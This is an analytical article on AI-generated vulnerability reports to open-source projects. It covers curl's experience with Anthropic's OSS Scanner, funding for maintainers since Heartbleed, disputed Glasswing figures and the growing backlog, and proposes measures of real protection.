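Maintainers used to complain mainly about the quality of reports. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described inboxes full of AI-written reports that lacked specific details. By October the complaint had changed. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that invented reports had practically stopped since the spring and that the new ones were typically accurate. curl had received hundreds of them within a few months, all with some help from AI. Accurate reports are in one way harder to deal with, because a maintainer can close a nonsensical report in minutes but has to act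 on a correct one.

Some opponents of AI tell Stenberg to ignore all such reports. Stenberg refuses, because a real flaw endangers curl's users whoever or whatever found it. Some of curl's maintainers also sell support contracts that promise secure releases. The project cannot dismiss minor vulnerabilities either, because the CVE system has an appeals process that lets someone else assign a CVE number if curl declines to.

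#### What a useful report contains

The policy at curl asks reporters to explain the problem "briefly and clearly in your own human voice". AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, so Stenberg wants a person to write a short first paragraph and put the full analysis below it. If Alder, the invented cloud company, were reporting its flaw in the shared decryption library, the first paragraph might read:

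> If a client sends a record with a stated length greater than its actual length, the server replies with up to 64 KB of its own memory. The flaw affects versions 3.2 to 3.6 with default settings. The attached script reproduces it in about a second.

A maintainer can tell from this who is at risk and how to check the claim. The script matters most, and AI has made it much easier to produce. The report should also include a tested patch, the reporter's reasons for the severity rating, and the result of a search for earlier reports of the same problem.

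It should also cover whether anyone would realistically run the code in the way that triggers the flaw. Models often find combinations of curl's options that no real application uses, or that fail so visibly that a developer would notice at once. These may be real bugs, but treating them as vulnerabilities creates work for the project and for everyone who has to respond to the advisory.

### How rivals have paid for shared code before

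In April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. One computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the server's private key. The flaw had been in released versions for two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently.

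OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer, although some of the richest companies in the world depended on it. Each company would have gained from better upkeep but could leave the others to pay for it. The same free-riding problem discourages banks from writing up attacks for their competitors.

Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Its founding backers included Amazon, Cisco, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, and each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. A committee of the backers chose which projects to fund, with advice from outside developers. The initiative funded two full-time developers for OpenSSL. It also supported OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers, and the software that keeps computers' clocks in step.

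OpenSSL improved. James Walden, a computer scientist who studied its history in 2020, found that the number of code changes per month had tripled by the end of 2016 and that the code had become markedly less complex. The developers had also found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Some of this improvement must have come from the attention that Heartbleed attracted, since volunteers and researchers arrived along with the money. Because the number of known flaws rose sharply while the software was getting safer, Walden concluded that such counts are a poor guide to a project's security, a problem that also applies to judging Glasswing by its totals.

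The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took over this work in 2020. Its founders included GitHub, Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Red Hat. The largest paying members have seats on its governing board, and a separate technical council oversees the engineering. In 2022 OpenSSF proposed a two-year, $150 million plan, and companies initially pledged about $30 million towards it.

Microsoft and Google started Alpha-Omega the same year with $5 million, and Amazon joined later. It gives grants to a few critical projects and was meant to scan about 10,000 others automatically. Its grants have paid for security staff at the foundations behind Python, Rust and Node.js. That is useful, but it's harder to show that it made attacks on those projects' users rarer.

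### The money on offer in 2026

The rival AI developers now have a joint fund to help maintainers sort and repair the large number of flaws being reported. The Linux Foundation announced the $12.5 million in grants in March 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven names represent five companies, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind.

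In August, Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers. The grants cover patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic also says it has supported two joint efforts to fix flaws, Akrites and Gold Eagle. OpenAI's help for individual projects is mostly free scanning and usage credits.

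| Fund | Started | Size | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | 2014 | $100,000 a year from each founding backer | Cash |
| Alpha-Omega | 2022 | $5 million at first | Cash |
| Joint grants from AI and cloud companies | March 2026 | $12.5 million | Grants |
| Glasswing donations | April 2026 | $4 million | Cash |
| Defender Advantage Fund | August 2026 | $35 million | Credits for Claude |

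The 2026 cash figures may overlap, because more than half of the Glasswing donations went to the same two initiatives that manage the joint grants.

A dollar of cash probably does more for repair than a dollar of credits, because maintainers' time is the scarce resource. Credits can pay for a model to reproduce a flaw, draft a patch and run tests, but not for a maintainer to take a month off from another job to decide whether the patch is right.

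The cash would also pay for few maintainers. If a full-time maintainer costs $150,000 a year, $12.5 million pays for about 83 for one year. By November, Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects, so the money would cover about one maintainer for every eight of them. The Core Infrastructure Initiative promised its support for three years, which lets a project hire someone. Providers should fund maintainers for as long as they keep scanning.

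### Anthropic's scanner for open source

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check the possible software flaws it finds before it reports them, but the firms can't keep up. By 8 October 2026, when Anthropic published *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000.

OSS Scanner, the free service that Anthropic launched that day, sends the model's reports straight to the maintainers who signed up, without the review. The idea comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fed unusual inputs to important open-source programs since 2016 to see what breaks. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, one factor in choosing projects is OpenSSF's criticality score. That score can rank a large, busy project above a fragile one, as the earlier example of two libraries showed.

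Patrick Cornelißen (2026), writing in German in *OSS Scanner*, argues that this solves a problem for Anthropic and moves the checking to maintainers. He suggests that whether it also solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. Anthropic partly agrees, saying the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That condition excludes many of the projects most likely to need help.

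There is a good case for letting maintainers choose whether to receive unchecked reports. They know their code better than an outside firm does, and some would rather get reports early than wait for them to be checked. By May, maintainers had asked for and received 1,129 unchecked reports. Waiting also carries a risk, because someone else may find a flaw while it is in Anthropic's queue.

#### curl's verdict

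curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November it received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner rated one of the vulnerabilities as medium severity and the other 44 as low.

A count after the first few days, when curl had published 34 of the reports, showed 19 rejected as vulnerabilities, six confirmed as low severity and nine awaiting a decision. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdict on all 45:

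| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong report recommended replacing correct code in curl with a version that would have created the vulnerability it described. A maintainer who merged every suggested patch to save time would have made curl less safe. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds* (2026) cites similar warnings from 1Password and Veracode that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

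The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), which is very good for an automated tool, but only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received from all sources turned out to be ordinary bugs, so the scanner was considerably worse than the average reporter at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Part of the difference is because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

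Stenberg's judgement was mixed. The reports were of high quality but far too long, and they labelled too many findings as vulnerabilities. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read the whole report and write the fix. By 18 November, the maintainers had dealt with all but 11 of the real problems. Stenberg was glad to have them fixed, but called the findings "trivial" and said curl might reconsider taking part if later scans produced more of the same.

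One heavily audited project is a hard test of finding flaws. A neglected library would probably yield more serious flaws, but its maintainers would have less time for the less serious reports. Anthropic could help both kinds of project by sending reports in small batches, most serious first, and letting maintainers set a minimum severity. Stenberg had to file each of the 45 reports as a separate GitHub issue, which took some scripting and a lot of manual work, and he spread them over several days to avoid overloading the team.

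#### Working in public

curl has also changed how it handles minor flaws. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low and medium-severity vulnerabilities on its public bug tracker. Only high and critical ones stay private. In Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the reason is survival: the key maintainers felt overloaded, and they expected the reports to keep coming for months.

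Publishing lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce the work on each report. Outsiders can question a severity rating, improve a fix or look for the same flaw elsewhere in the code. Before the change, researchers with AI tools did this only after curl announced its fixes, when mistakes were more awkward to correct. But publishing also shows attackers the minor flaws earlier. Stenberg accepts this for flaws that are "not terrible", and over 90% of the reports curl had received in the last few years were below high severity.

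### What the counts cover

People on both sides of the argument about Glasswing quote large numbers that measure different things.

| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 129,000 | Anthropic's survey of some Glasswing partners | Flaws that partners verified from April to July, fixed or not |
| 37,966 | Anthropic's open-source dashboard, 2 November | Everything its models flagged in open-source code, before checking |
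| 6,009 | Same | Findings that outside firms confirmed, out of 6,376 they reviewed |
| 5,087 | Same | Findings reported to maintainers |
| 629 | Same | Reported flaws that Anthropic knows projects have patched |
| 217 | VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger, 2 November | Entries marked as fixed |
| 442 | VulnCheck's own tracking, 9 November | CVE numbers it traces to Anthropic |
| 2 | VulnCheck | Those of the 442 that attackers are known to have used |

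The largest figure is the hardest to check. According to Anthropic, quoted in The Hacker News, only a subset of partners answered its survey, and it expects the true impact "to be at least five times higher". That would follow only if the partners that didn't answer found about as much as those that did, but firms with impressive results may have been more willing to reply. Partners also have no common definition of a verified vulnerability, and curl's experience shows how much the count depends on the definition.

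In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings, a ratio of about 0.6%, and says this looks like "a staggering failure". But most of those findings were unchecked suggestions that no maintainer had seen, so maintainers could not have fixed them. Dividing the 629 patches by the 5,087 reports gives 12%, though even this is unfair to maintainers who had received their reports only the week before.

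Combining the partners' figure with the open-source ones would be worse, because the partners' flaws are largely in their own products and private systems. A company that repairs its own payment service usually deploys the new version without a CVE number or an entry in Anthropic's ledger, so nobody can work out from the 442 CVEs what share of the 129,000 flaws partners fixed. Even in open source, CVE numbers don't match findings one for one. A FreeBSD flaw in the ledger has two numbers, and many projects ship a fix without requesting a number.

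#### Why the ledger shows so few fixes

Anthropic publishes a ledger of coded fingerprints, one for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each fingerprint commits Anthropic to the details of a finding without revealing them, so outsiders can later check that the details weren't changed. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. The ledger shows fewer fixed flaws than the dashboard (217 against 629), probably because Anthropic marks a flaw as fixed in the ledger only once its details are public, but counts the patch on the dashboard when it learns of it.

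The gap already existed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Garrity wondered whether AI had compiled the ledger without enough review. VulnCheck's November article uses only the ledger's lower figures. But the article's own count of 442 CVEs is twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is far behind.

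VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates, which Anthropic defines as findings that match others of its own. They rose from two in September to 1,654 in November, and Garrity takes this as proof that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. If someone else already knew of a flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn instead, and there were 419 withdrawals of all kinds. The duplicates are still embarrassing, because Anthropic says it had already reported many of them. Some maintainers must have spent time on the same flaw twice. Garrity's better evidence of delay is the 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

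VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it benefits when people doubt the AI companies' numbers and look for another source. But it publishes the list behind its CVE count, so anyone can check the count. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic about the criticism for *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* and had received no answer by publication on 11 November. Anthropic explains the duplicates on its dashboard without mentioning VulnCheck.

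#### True positives and severity

Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. VulnCheck doubts this because curl's maintainers confirmed so few. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's rate includes flaws that the project already knew about or that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. By a similarly generous standard, curl's rate was 91%.

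There is a similar disagreement about severity. The outside firms matched Claude's rating exactly on 88% of 1,868 findings. But among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, though busy ones may also prefer a lower rating that gives them more time to fix the flaw. A provider can better predict what maintainers will treat as urgent from their own ratings than from those of the firms it pays.

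#### What two exploited flaws mean

The two flaws that attackers have used are in Ghost, a publishing system, and Rejetto HTTP File Server. Garrity argues that if only 2 of 442 are useful to attackers, the danger was exaggerated. But a successful programme would produce the same result, since it aims to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. The count also leaves out undetected attacks. With only two cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%, so the figure isn't yet strong evidence for either side.

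### The backlog

VulnCheck compares figures from 8 September and 2 November. In the eight weeks between those dates, total findings rose by 11,813, about 1,500 a week, while the ledger gained 15 fixes, about two a week. The dashboard's patch count rose by 208 over roughly the same period, about 26 a week. That is more than thirteen times the ledger's rate, but far below the rate of new findings.

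Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives Anthropic's figures for 22 May. Comparing them with the figures for 2 November shows where the backlog builds up.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
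| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The true flow of reports was somewhat higher, because Anthropic removed the duplicates before publishing the November total.

About 31,600 findings at Anthropic have had no outside review. At 191 a week, the reviewing firms would need more than three years to clear them, even if the models stopped scanning today. Maintainers also have a growing backlog. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November, and at 26 patches a week these would also take more than three years to clear.

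Both estimates are pessimistic. Maintainers will decide that some findings aren't worth fixing and will repair others without Anthropic noticing. Better models may also produce patches that need less checking. But reports have been arriving six to seven times as fast as patches, and hiring more reviewers would only move findings from the first queue to the second.

A provider could instead limit how many open reports it has with each project. If the limit is ten, a project with ten open reports would get another only after closing one, unless the new flaw is critical. In the meantime, the provider could use the model to test draft patches. But it would knowingly hold back flaws that users remain exposed to, and a thief who broke in would find a longer list of them. That seems acceptable for low-severity flaws. For serious ones, the provider should report the flaw and pay for someone to help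 fix it.

### Measures that would show protection

SRLabs, a German security firm, argued after an earlier round of Anthropic findings that the number of vulnerabilities found is not an outcome. An open-source flaw stops being a risk only once maintainers accept the report, merge a fix and release it, and users adopt the release. Four measures would track flaws through to adoption.

#### Time to fix

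Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. If that average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out most of the 530 that Anthropic had reported by then. If projects fixed 10 of 100 flaws in two weeks and never fixed the other 90, the average would still be two weeks. Anthropic already has the dates it would need to calculate a better measure, the share of all reported flaws fixed within 30, 90 and 180 days of the report. Each share would count only flaws reported at least that many days ago.

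#### Share of users patched

A patch protects only those who install it. If a million machines run a flawed program, we can measure their exposure by counting the days each machine is vulnerable over the following 90 days.

| | Fast fix, slow users | Slower fix, fast users |
|---|---|---|
| Fix released | Day 10 | Day 20 |
| Users who install it at once | 40% | 90% |
| Exposure before the release | 10 million machine-days | 20 million |
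| Exposure after the release | 48 million | 7 million |
| Total | 58 million | 27 million |

One project took twice as long as the other to write its fix, but its users had less than half the exposure. Browser makers can measure installation directly because their programs check for updates. Researchers can scan the internet for servers running old versions. Libraries built into other products are the hardest to track, so a provider could ask its recipients to report when their own products adopted the fix.

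#### Flaws fixed before attackers found them

For each flaw, a provider could record whether the first known attack came before the report, between the report and the patch, after the patch, or not at all. Attacks between the report and the patch would suggest that repair is too slow or that details of the flaw leaked, while attacks after the patch would suggest that users are slow to install it.

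Most flaws will have no known attack, so it will be unclear whether attackers would have found them. To test this retrospectively, researchers could scan the April 2026 versions of important programs with the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Kimi finds a flaw that a Glasswing member had fixed by September, the fix probably denied attackers a flaw they could now find themselves. If Kimi can't find it, fixing it early has had less benefit so far. Researchers would need to account for the possibility that the model's training data described the flaw.

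#### Comparable firms without access

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar firms that got access at different times. Anthropic admitted groups in April, June and October, so researchers could compare firms admitted in June with firms that qualified then but waited until October. The two groups must be alike in other ways, which is hard to achieve when a provider admits the most important firms first.

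Serious breaches are also too rare for a small study to show whether access reduces them. If 5% of firms suffer one each year and access cuts that to 2.5%, a study would need about 900 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. If access cuts the rate only to 4%, the study would need about 6,700 in each group. Project Glasswing had only about 200 members after its June expansion.

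Researchers would do better to measure a more common outcome. An independent testing team could spend the same number of days attacking each firm's systems, without knowing which firms had the model, and count the serious weaknesses it finds. A few dozen firms with the model and a few dozen without it might then be enough. When a provider next has more qualified applicants than places, it could choose by lottery among those of equal priority, which would make the two groups comparable from the start.
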